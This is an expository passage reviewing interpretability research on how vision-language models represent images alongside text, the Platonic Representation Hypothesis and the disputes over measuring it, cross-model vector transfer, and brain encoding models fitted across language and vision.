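The amount of training data may matter less for grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that languages share syntactic mechanisms to the extent that they are structurally similar, and that the amount of training data in each has little effect. It describes several "hubs" of similar languages. A single hub anchored in the dominant language therefore poorly describes how these models handle syntax, though the finding is compatible with a shared region for meaning.

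## Images and text inside vision-language models

Wu and colleagues found that LLaVA's representation of a photograph is only slightly closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. More recent experiments track individual image patches through the language model, and their results differ on whether patches resemble words as soon as they enter the model, only in its last layers, or never.

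### From patches to tokens

In models such as LLaVA, a small network called the projector converts the vision encoder's vector v(i) for each image patch to the width of the residual stream. The results then go in front of the embeddings e(i) of the text tokens:

[proj(v(1)), …, proj(v(n)), e(1), …, e(m)]

Researchers call the first n vectors visual tokens, although they are not entries in a vocabulary. The simplest method trains only the projector and keeps the encoder and the language model fixed. The loss is the sum of −log p(y(t)) over the words y(t) of the caption, where p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the image and the earlier words.

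Vision-language models test sharing differently from CLIP because the same layers process both visual and text vectors, and the loss rewards only predicting the right words, not a high cosine similarity between an image and its caption. The projector could place visual tokens anywhere in the residual stream from which later layers can extract those words. Visual tokens may still end up near text with the same meaning, but training does not explicitly require it.

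The prompt's text cannot cause the resemblance either, because images usually come first and each position can attend only to earlier ones. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) nevertheless found that visual tokens in deep layers could be broken down into concepts with a meaning in both pictures and words, such as "dog". That content must come from the encoder, the projector or the language model's own weights.

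### Evidence that images join text late

*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that, at the input, the cosine similarity between a visual token and its closest word embedding is usually only about 0.1. At the output layer, the words decoded from visual tokens often match the corresponding image patches. The paper takes this as a sign that the language model translates images into text as it processes them.

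Suharitdamrong and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, tested whether this depends on how the image enters the model. They trained models on the same data with the same vision encoder, but inserted the image in three ways. One put visual tokens in the context, as described above. The other two supplied image features separately to individual layers, one through extra attention blocks and the other through the model's existing attention.

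One study compared the modalities by projecting the hidden states of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights onto three dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. With in-context insertion, image and text states formed separate narrow cones in the middle layers and merged in the last layers. With the other two methods, they stayed separate at every layer.

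The contrast between the methods comes partly from their design. When each layer receives its own projection of the encoder's output, the image vectors do not pass through the residual stream, so the language model cannot move them towards text. A three-dimensional plot can also hide a separation in the remaining dimensions.

Better measurements do support some mixing. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared image and text states from 10,000 captioned photographs. In a version of LLaVA, the median cosine similarity between image and text states rose from 0.2 in the first layers to 0.5 in the last. The researchers also clustered the states and scored how well the clusters matched the modalities, where 1 means that every cluster contained only one modality. The score fell from almost 1 to about 0.6.

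Late merging is less clearly useful. LLaVA learns to predict only text, so it doesn't use the last layer's output at ordinary image positions. The final layers may push image states towards the vocabulary simply because their weights do this to every state.

### How the lens changes the answer

The logit lens generally gives the same late picture, but it compares a state only with the unembedding. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that a visual token should instead be compared with words in context. They ran 2.99 million image captions through each language model and stored the words' hidden states at eight layers. LatentLens searches all eight layers for the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to a visual token, then returns the words and sentences they came from. For example, a patch of a clock tower matched "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower.

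Krojer and colleagues trained projectors for nine combinations of three language models and three vision encoders, leaving everything else fixed, and also tested six existing vision-language models. GPT-5 judged a token interpretable if at least one of the lens's top five words fitted the patch, was conceptually related to it or described something elsewhere in the image. Its verdicts agreed substantially with human ones (κ = 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). These are the averages over all 15 models and the layers studied:

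| Lens | What it compares the visual token with | Interpretable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Unembedding vectors | 24% |
| Embedding lens | Input embeddings of vocabulary tokens | 32% |
| LatentLens | Hidden states of words in captions | 68% |

In the nine controlled models, the logit lens made fewer than a quarter of the tokens interpretable in the early layers, but 60–80% in late layers of the models built on OLMo. LatentLens made 60–85% interpretable at almost every layer, including the input. The results differ partly because the logit lens tends to show what a model would output next. For an image of the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

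Visual tokens at the model's input were usually most similar to text states from its middle layers rather than its input layer. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo and the SigLIP encoder, most of the nearest text states came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was from. The projector seems to output something like a word that the model has already partly processed. The same resemblance appeared with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without any text, so it doesn't require an encoder that has learned to match images to captions.

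The 68% figure is generous because the judge accepted words for things elsewhere in the image and every stored sentence describes a picture. The nearest text state can also be far away, as the dog and car vectors showed. LatentLens is therefore evidence that, from the first layer, image states are closer to text states with related meanings than to other text states. This is compatible with a wide gap between the modalities that narrows in later layers.

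Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*) reached a similar conclusion using input embeddings, which had performed poorly in Krojer and colleagues' tests. They checked whether the names of objects in a photograph appeared among the five vocabulary tokens nearest to any of its visual tokens. In early and middle layers, this recovered the names better than the logit lens did. The test is easier than Krojer and colleagues' because a name needs to appear for only one patch.

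They also found that only about 60% of visual tokens carry information about the particular image. The rest are nearly the same for every image, and removing one group of them changed LLaVA-1.5's average benchmark score only from 52.7 to 52.8. The informative tokens had lengths typical of states in the middle layers. This agrees with the Mid-Layer Leap, though Krojer and colleagues compared directions rather than lengths.

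### Editing an image with words

LatentLens was weak on some large models, and its developers did not test whether its readings affect what a model writes. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They identified the attention heads (separate units of a layer's attention) that Qwen3-VL and two other model families use to read words in pictures. Disabling the top 10% of heads destroyed this ability. When they forced the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers".

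Each head multiplies the state it attends to by a fixed matrix. Summing these matrices over the selected heads gives one matrix M, and the new lens applies it before the unembedding:

verbalization lens(h) = logit lens(M h)

This gave readable words from layer 0. It performed about as well as LatentLens on most models and scored 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, so the low LatentLens score on that model came at least partly from the lens. The result shows that the information is already present at layer 0 in a form that the model's own heads can convert into words. It does not show that image patches lie near words at that layer, because a matrix can map one region of the space onto another, as the rotation between English and French vectors did.

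The conversion also works in reverse. If u is the unembedding vector of a word, an approximate inverse of M gives a direction d for that word in the image states. To replace an ant with an iPod, Feucht and colleagues edited every visual token at every layer:

h ← h − λ d(ant) + α λ d(iPod), with λ = (h · d(ant)) / ‖d(ant)‖²

Here λ measures how much "ant" a state contains, so patches without an ant barely change. With α = 4, Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish resting on a plant stem. The same method made Qwen3-VL-8B describe a tractor as a revolver modified to look like a car. Over 256 images, these edits worked better than edits with the plain unembedding vectors.

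This is the best evidence here for interchangeability between text and images, but it is limited. The researchers exchanged only one concept, leaving the ant's colour and the background unchanged, and they had to add the new concept at a greater strength than the old one had. They also had to convert the text vector first. For vision-language models built on a language model, the evidence supports relative co-location and the exchange of single concepts after a mapping, but not strict co-location or the exchange of a whole image state for a text state.

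### Telling an image from a caption

The remaining separation can be useful because a model sometimes has to identify where information came from. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, measured the separation at the embedding layer, before the language model has processed anything. They took one image token and one text token from each of 200 sampled image-caption pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between tokens of different modalities. A linear classifier distinguished image tokens from text tokens without error.

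To test whether models use this, the researchers gave 11 of them a photograph with a caption that described something else, and asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. They scored the usable answers by

selectivity = (answers from the requested source − answers from the other source) / all usable answers

A model that always answers from the right source scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored almost 1. Smaller models often confused the sources. Models whose input format marks the start and end of an image did better than those without such markers.

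When the researchers removed the markers from three of the best models, the models still answered questions about the image easily, but their accuracy on the caption fell to about chance. Swapping the markers lowered selectivity without reversing it, so the models relied more on the properties of the image tokens than on the markers. The need for a marker also depended on the wording of the question. Qwen2.5-VL-32B hardly needed one to find "the text" but did need one to find "the document", presumably because any words in a prompt are text but few are a document.

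Markers also affect the tokens around them. The researchers saved the hidden states of the image and caption from a run with markers and inserted them into a run without markers. This raised selectivity for captions from near chance to about 0.6 in Gemma and Qwen.

In a further experiment, they trained two vectors to make a model answer from the wrong source, adding one to the image's part of the prompt and the other to the caption's. Adding the vectors at the markers in the early and middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B lowered selectivity to nearly −1. The model still described the other source's content, so it can apparently represent where something came from separately from what it means, much as multilingual models partly separate language from concept. The vectors worked less well in late layers.

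### Why the modalities start apart

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the fact that an image has already passed through a whole vision encoder when it reaches the language model, whereas a text token starts as an entry in an embedding table. They suggest that the early layers therefore work mainly on the text and that the model uses the image in later layers.

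Most of the evidence comes from PaliGemma 3B, which has 18 layers. The nearest neighbours of a word embedding were mostly variants of the same word, while those of an image patch showing blueberries were visually related patches. Image states changed little until about layer 10. Copying image states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 barely changed the output (a divergence of 0.20), but doing the same with text states changed it drastically (34.23).

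The researchers replaced a few visual tokens in each prompt with the most similar words from the caption. Attention to those positions rose, which the researchers attribute to the model treating text as less fully processed.

The patching comparison is uneven because the text patch overwrote the positions that produce the answer, while the image patch came when few layers remained to process the image. The rise in attention also has a simpler explanation, since PaliGemma attends several times more to text tokens than to visual ones at every layer. Inserting unrelated words would show whether meaning or preparation matters. The experiments used only 100–200 samples, and Shanbhag and colleagues did not retrain a model to test their account.

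Other work does support the claim that image states change little. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, combined image states from one layer with text states from a later layer in three model families. The captions kept almost the same meaning however far apart the layers were, whereas using text states from the wrong layer damaged them. Removing the image tokens after an early layer also damaged captions, so later layers still use the image states even though they hardly change them.

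If image tokens arrive already processed, part of the gap that Hua and colleagues measured may exist because they compared those tokens with raw word embeddings. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens best match text states from the middle layers. Repeating the measurement with those states would show how much of the gap remains.

### Models trained on images from the start

A model that learns images and text together might be expected to share more between them. Chameleon is one such model. According to *MoMa* (2024), its tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 discrete tokens from a set of 8,192. These image tokens belong to the same vocabulary as the text tokens, and the model learns to predict both. *MoMa* lists a shared representation space among the advantages of this design.

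Serra and colleagues found the opposite in Chameleon and Emu3, another model of this type. In both sizes of Chameleon, the median cosine between image and text states stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3, the median fell from 0.2 to about 0 in the last layers. Every cluster in both models contained only one modality.

Information still has to pass from image to text, and in these models much of it passes through a single token that marks the end of the image. The researchers blocked attention from text either to this token or to the image tokens before it, and scored the resulting captions on MSCOCO:

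| Model | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The bottleneck is less complete in Emu3, where blocking the image tokens hurt the model's answers to questions about pictures more than blocking the marker did. Replacing the marker's state with one from a picture of a different animal made the new animal more probable than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, but had no effect in LLaVA. Because this swaps one image for another, it does not show that images and text are interchangeable. Wu and colleagues tested that more directly, though on a small scale, by editing Chameleon's colour patches with English words.

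Training from scratch is not the only possible cause of the separation, because Chameleon and Emu3 also generate images and use tokenizers that encode local detail instead of the objects in a scene. Generating images can't be enough by itself to separate the modalities, since they mix in the late layers of Janus and VILA-U, which also generate images but build on an existing language model. Serra and colleagues suspect that all three factors contribute. They did not test models trained from scratch with an image encoder that supplies higher-level, continuous features. Such a test would help distinguish the effect of joint training from that of the tokenizer.

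## Whether separately trained models converge on one representation

LLaVA and Chameleon both learn from images paired with text, so some resemblance between their image and text states is unsurprising. Huh and colleagues argue that a vision model trained only on photographs and a language model trained only on text also come to resemble each other, without any paired data. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks with different objectives, training data and modalities are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of one world, and better models are supposed to recover more of that world.

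The hypothesis concerns matching geometry, not co-location.

### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each pair of models, they measured the average fraction of ten nearest neighbours that an image and its caption shared. This overlap rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text, and better vision models also overlapped more with language models. The highest score was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment blurred by noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain.

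"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a varied set of visual tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another in many ways. Language models whose representations were closer to those of the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. The language-model result is weaker evidence for convergence, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and size could independently raise both their similarity to DINOv2 and their test scores.

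### The argument in premises

Huh and colleagues also give reasons to expect convergence. Their argument has five premises:

1. More data and more tasks leave fewer representations that work well for all of them.
2. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
3. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, networks favour simple ones, and larger networks do so more strongly.
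4. The best representation records which events in the world tend to occur together.
5. Images and text both preserve this record, because each observation corresponds to exactly one event.

If all five are true, vision and language models should approach the same geometry as they grow.

The fourth and fifth premises come from a mathematical model of an idealised world. In this world, a network looks at pairs of observations and learns to tell whether they occurred close together in time. Huh and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the dot product of two observations' vectors then equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

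K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

K(a, b) is the logarithm of P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)), where P(a, b) is the probability of drawing a and b as a nearby pair, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose terriers, hounds and dog leads each make up 10% of the observations in a stream of pictures, and 4% of nearby pairs combine a terrier with a lead and 1% combine a hound with a lead. K is then log 4, or 1.39, for the terrier and the lead, and 0 for the hound and the lead. If a stream of text uses a separate word for each of these objects, the probabilities are the same, and the text model ends up with the same dot products.

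If the text calls both animals "dog", K for "dog" and "lead" is log 2.5, or 0.92, which matches neither value. The fifth premise is therefore the weakest. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may not capture a total solar eclipse. They suggest that the amount of information two inputs share may limit how far two models can align. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions aligned better with their images. They also looked at colour, where words and pixels correspond fairly closely. Colours arranged by how often they occur together in images, and colour words arranged by how often they occur together in text, both roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive.

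The second premise does not guarantee a single best representation. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a simplified model, the embedded deep linear network, in which convergence can be perfect. Even there, most of the lowest-loss solutions are not platonic, so convergence depends on which solution training reaches. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove a related result for a linear autoencoder, where the training procedure determines whether two runs agree on distances. They also prove that, in a small contrastive model, learners with different objectives come to agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. Their experiments on these models confirmed the main predictions, but several of those predictions failed in trained networks outside the theorems' assumptions.

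Huh and colleagues offer pointwise mutual information as only one candidate for the shared representation, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on what models converge to. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores could not settle the question. A state that responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren suggest a more modest reading, in which models converge on shared statistics of whatever generates their data, without any claim about what the vectors refer to.

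### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

Wide models inflate CKA, and a search for the best pair of layers favours deep models. Gröger and colleagues asked how much of the trend is left after correcting for both. Their procedure for one pair of models is as follows:

1. Calculate the score s for the images and their true captions.
2. Keep the images in order, shuffle the captions and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times (200 times in their tests on artificial data).
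3. Pool the true score with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ that only about the top 5% exceed.
4. Report the calibrated score, max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

Calibration sets a score that shuffled captions could easily reach to 0 and keeps perfect agreement at 1. If a narrow model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, its calibrated score is 0.125. A wider model might score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45, which calibrates to about 0.09. Calibration therefore reverses which of the two models looks better aligned.

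To correct for the search over layers, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, take the best score over all layer pairs, and build the threshold from these best scores. Correcting each pair of layers separately is not enough, because in their tests with random vectors the best corrected score still rose with the number of layers.

They then repeated the experiment of Huh and colleagues with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear CKA, the correlation between a language model's quality and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which items were close but not in how close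 they were. Comparisons between video and language models gave the same pattern.

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement because the Platonic hypothesis is stronger and implies it.

Shi and colleagues dispute the negative half of this result. The calibration threshold is the best score among shuffled layers, which tends to be higher for models whose vectors vary along more directions. The threshold can therefore rise with model size and cancel a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of individual models, without comparing images with text. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the calibrated trend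 in CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The finding about neighbours holds under either method.

### Fifteen million images

Koepke and colleagues accept that images and text share some neighbours but argue that 1,024 items are too few to show more than coarse agreement. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a red car may be any other vehicle because there is nothing closer, so a vision model and a language model can easily agree. In a collection of millions, both models can make reasonable choices and still pick different items, with the vision model finding a car in the same pose and the language model finding a caption about the same make of car.

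They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the collection in which each model searches for neighbours. With DINOv2 and a 3-billion-weight OpenLLaMA model, the results were as follows:

| | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Overlap of single nearest neighbour | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would share neighbours at every scale, so an overlap below 1% means partial agreement rather than convergence, even if it is far above chance. When they set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew, but the nearest 1% of 15 million items is still 150,000. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they consider the evidence for local neighbourhoods coarse as well.

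Part of this fall comes from comparing more items. Suppose the distances from a photograph to the other items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a second model changes each distance by up to 0.05. With 100 items, the ten nearest lie within 0.1, and many of them are also among the second model's ten nearest. With 10,000 items, the ten nearest lie within 0.001, and the same changes replace nearly all of them. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the loss of overlap depends on how many items cross the boundary of the neighbourhood. They attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to this boundary moving inwards as items are added.

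This explains the fall, but the fall still matters. Koepke and colleagues repeated the enlargement with pairs of models of the same modality, such as two OpenLLaMA models or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder. The boundary moved inwards for these pairs too, but their overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Image and text models therefore disagree about small distances much more than two language models or two vision models do.

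Newer language models have also weakened the original trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models on the original 1,024 pairs and examined those that beat Llama 3 70B, the strongest in the original study, on at least one benchmark. They extended the earlier linear fit to predict these models' alignment with DINOv2. For four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). For two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). All of these tests used a DINOv2 vision model, and keeping the vision model fixed could itself limit alignment. The experiment therefore shows that improving the language model alone has stopped helping much, but not what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

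Real images and captions also do not match one to one. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 captions per image, or 12 generated images per caption, neighbour overlap fell. An image's nearest neighbour may then be another image with the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour describes a different scene. They attribute the drop to the measure rather than the models, and a version of the measure with a variable neighbourhood size stayed stable.

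They looked for what images and text do share by comparing models on ImageNet photographs and captions of up to 500 words. They measured agreement by CKA and by representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances. Agreement between two vision models served as a ceiling. Image and text models reached 83–92% of this ceiling by CKA but only 51–58% by RSA. Agreement rose with caption length up to about 100–250 words and then stopped rising, so missing description can explain only part of the difference. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions along which the vectors varied most, and adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55.

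They conclude that the two modalities share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. Their figures for single classes fit this conclusion less well. Among photographs of the same class, agreement reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling, about the same proportion as for the class averages (0.79 against 0.94). The largest shortfall was in the ordering of all distances at once, rather than in the finest distinctions.

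### Relations or distances?

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ both in scale and in whether distances count. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed both at once, so their results do not show which one matters. The paper instead uses a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of the n − 1 links that two models' trees have in common.

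After the same calibration against shuffled pairs, both neighbour overlap and tree overlap generally rose with model capacity. The researchers then made each shared link count for less if the models disagreed about its length. If the lengths in the two models, after rescaling, are a and b, the link counts for

w = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

where τ now sets the tolerance instead of the calibration threshold. As they lowered τ, the scores fell and the trends flattened for neighbours and trees alike. They conclude that models converge on relations between items, near and far, but much less on distances.

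Their strict settings, however, require nearly exact agreement. For lengths of 0.50 and 0.55, w is 0.91 at τ = 1 but less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. Even a 1% difference lowers w to 0.37 at τ = 0.01, and they used τ values as low as 0.0001. Almost any two trained networks would fail this test, so the flat trends at the strict end are weak evidence about whether distances roughly agree.

Shi and colleagues also doubt that tree overlap is separate, global evidence. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links shared between trees for the image-text pairs they studied. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance but showed no established trend with model size.

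They arrange these measures in a lattice, an ordering in which some criteria are stronger than others and some are not comparable. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. Suppose one model puts a cat, a fox and a car at distances 1, 2 and 9 from a dog, and another puts them at 1, 5 and 6. The models agree on the order, and therefore on the dog's k nearest neighbours for any given k, but not on the distances. Equal distances guarantee the same order, and the same order guarantees the same k neighbours, but the reverse does not follow. Neighbour sets and spanning trees are not comparable, since neither determines the other.

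The mathematical argument of Huh and colleagues predicts agreement on all distances, a strict criterion, while their evidence comes from neighbour sets, a much weaker one. Researchers who apply different criteria can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models without anyone having made a mistake. The criterion a shared code should meet depends on its use. Retrieval needs only the right neighbours, but moving a vector from one model into another by rotation also requires the distances to agree, at least approximately.

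### Carrying a word from one model into another

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, test exactly this. They do not compare how models represent a given sentence or photograph. They compare the directions along which a change to a hidden state makes a model more likely to produce a given word. These directions come from the Jacobian lens. If u(t) is the unembedding vector of word t and J(ℓ) is the average Jacobian at layer ℓ, the word's direction at that layer is

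v(t) = J(ℓ)ᵀ u(t)

In the toy model with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "chien", suppose the later layers swap the two coordinates. The direction for "dog" is then (0, 1), because increasing the second coordinate before the swap makes the model more likely to output "dog". The set of these directions for all words is the model's J-space. The same calculation works for an image classifier, with one vector for each class instead of each word.

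The J-spaces of 23 language models from five families had clearly matching geometry. Debiased CKA over 1,456 words averaged 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 with the words shuffled. Much of this similarity was already present in the unembedding vectors, which scored 0.64 on their own. Murphy and Brostow used a debiased measure and compared models at fixed relative depths, so neither width nor a search over layers can explain these scores.

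They then fitted a rotation between the J-spaces of two language models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words from one model into the other. Steering with a word's vector also changes the probabilities of other words. For example, steering towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The researchers compared these side effects with those of the receiving model's own vector for the same word. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the rotation and 0.78 with the best unrestricted linear map. The rotation's correlation was 92% of the unrestricted map's in both middle and late layers. The two maps steered equally strongly in late layers, each raising the log-probability of the target word by 17.6 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

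Murphy and Brostow took vectors from language models, most of them trained only on text, rotated them, and added them inside three kinds of model that work with images: Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures; SDXL, which generates pictures from text; and 19 vision transformers trained, without any text, to sort photographs into the 1,000 numbered ImageNet classes. They always fitted the rotation on words or classes other than the ones they tested.

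| Receiver and measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B: names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL: draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| ImageNet classifiers: rise in class score (nats) | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Language models, vectors from the classifiers: rise in word score (nats) | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

In Qwen3-VL, adding the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" to the patches of a dog photograph made the model report an elephant. When the photograph showed two dogs side by side, changing only one half made the model report the new object in that half alone on 92% of tests. This is good evidence that the vector changes how the model represents a particular part of the image. Part of the effect is less specific, since the model also named the new object on 38% of unrelated photographs and 26% of plain grey images.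 Word vectors based only on which words occur together, rotated in the same way, succeeded on 51% of tests.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL learned from pictures with text, so their agreement with language models does not show that separately trained models converge. The ImageNet classifiers are the relevant test, and vectors transferred to them only partially. Vectors rotated into a classifier's space had 20–23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors. Closely related classes rose about two-thirds as much as the target class, and the target rose more than all of them in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. A vector for one breed of dog would therefore mostly push the classifier towards dogs in general.

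Murphy and Brostow also tried 14 vision models from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, which learn from images without labels. They added a linear classifier to each model to give it class vectors. The J-spaces of these models overlapped with those of language models by 0.140, less than the 0.174 measured after replacing the trained layers with random ones, and the overlap declined as the vision models got larger. The models' ordinary activations did align with those of language models, at 0.215. J-space agreement seems to require that the whole network has learned to produce categories, which Murphy and Brostow state as a limit of their result. Koepke and colleagues also used DINOv2 for most of their tests.

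The study therefore answers part of the criticism. Rotation works only if angles and relative distances roughly agree, so models can share more than lists of neighbours, at least for the vectors of words and classes. This agreement is strong between language models, but Koepke and colleagues had already found high agreement within a modality. Between classifiers and language models, neighbour overlap was 0.245 across 161 class names, and shuffling the names within broad categories lowered it to 0.068. Classifiers and language models thus agree on finer distinctions than "animal" or "vehicle", roughly down to single nouns.

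Koepke and colleagues' objection concerns distinctions finer than words or classes. Their vision and language models disagreed about which of many thousands of similar photographs or captions were closest. Each vector in J-space belongs to a word or a class rather than an individual photograph, and the main experiments used only single-token words. Two photographs of the same car in different poses would share one vector, "car", so the rotation could succeed on every word without resolving the disagreement about poses.

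## Predicting brain activity across language and vision

Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge because they model the same world. If that is right, the argument should extend to brains, which learn about this world through several senses. Neuroscientists test this idea with encoding models, which predict a person's brain activity from the vectors a network produces for whatever the person is seeing or hearing. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent brain-scanning studies, 22 of which used encoding models. A few researchers have also fitted an encoding model to one modality and tested it on another.

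### How an encoding model works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a value for each one about every two seconds.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers can transfer across language and vision*, used recordings of five people who had listened to two hours of spoken stories with their eyes closed and watched two hours of short film clips. They modelled the stories in four steps:

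1. They ran the transcripts through BridgeTower, a transformer trained on images with captions, and took a vector of 768 entries for each word.
2. They matched the vectors to the times of the scans and made four copies, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds to allow for the slow blood response.
3. For each voxel, they found the weights w that best predicted its recorded values from the delayed vectors.
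4. They used the weights to predict the voxel's activity during a story they had left out, and scored the prediction by its correlation r with the recording.

The third step is a regression with a penalty on large weights:

minimise Σ (y(t) − x(t) · w)² + λ ‖w‖²

Here y(t) is the voxel's value at scan t, x(t) contains the 4 × 768 = 3,072 delayed features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two hours of scanning produce only about 3,600 values per voxel, so without the penalty the model would mostly fit noise. For the films, the researchers ran single frames through BridgeTower without text and averaged the vectors within each two-second interval.

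A good score shows that the network's features contain information related to the voxel's activity that a weighted sum can extract, but it doesn't show that the brain calculates those features.

### One hub or many meeting points

The hub-and-spoke theory is one account of how the brain could connect language and vision, and Wu and colleagues named their semantic hub hypothesis after it. In *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition*, Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues describe "spokes", which are areas specialised for sight, sound, speech, movement and so on, and a single hub in the anterior (front) temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. The hub learns how information from the spokes fits together into concepts. The researchers argue that direct links between the spokes would not be enough, because the relationship between how things look or sound and what they are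 is too complex.

The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that destroys tissue in this region. Patients lose knowledge of almost every kind of concept except simple numbers, whether the test uses words, pictures or sounds. Knowledge of unfamiliar and atypical things goes first, so someone in the early stages may recognise a robin as a bird but not an ostrich. Experiments on healthy people also support the theory. Disrupting the side of the anterior temporal lobe with magnetic pulses slowed judgements about all kinds of objects, while disrupting a parietal area involved in handling objects mainly affected judgements about man-made ones.

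An older theory proposes several convergence zones across the brain, each combining particular kinds of information. Evidence from patients does not entirely rule it out. Popham (2021) notes in *Investigating Relationships Between Semantic Representations in the Human Brain* that researchers still disagree about whether semantic dementia damages concepts or mainly the connection between concepts and words.

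### From stories to films and back

An encoding model fitted on stories can predict responses to films only if the same features describe both. Suppose a simplified model has two features, for people and places, and a voxel's weights after fitting on stories are 0.8 and −0.3. For a film scene with values of 1 for people and 0.5 for places, the model predicts a response of 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. This prediction will tend to be right if the voxel also responds to people in films.

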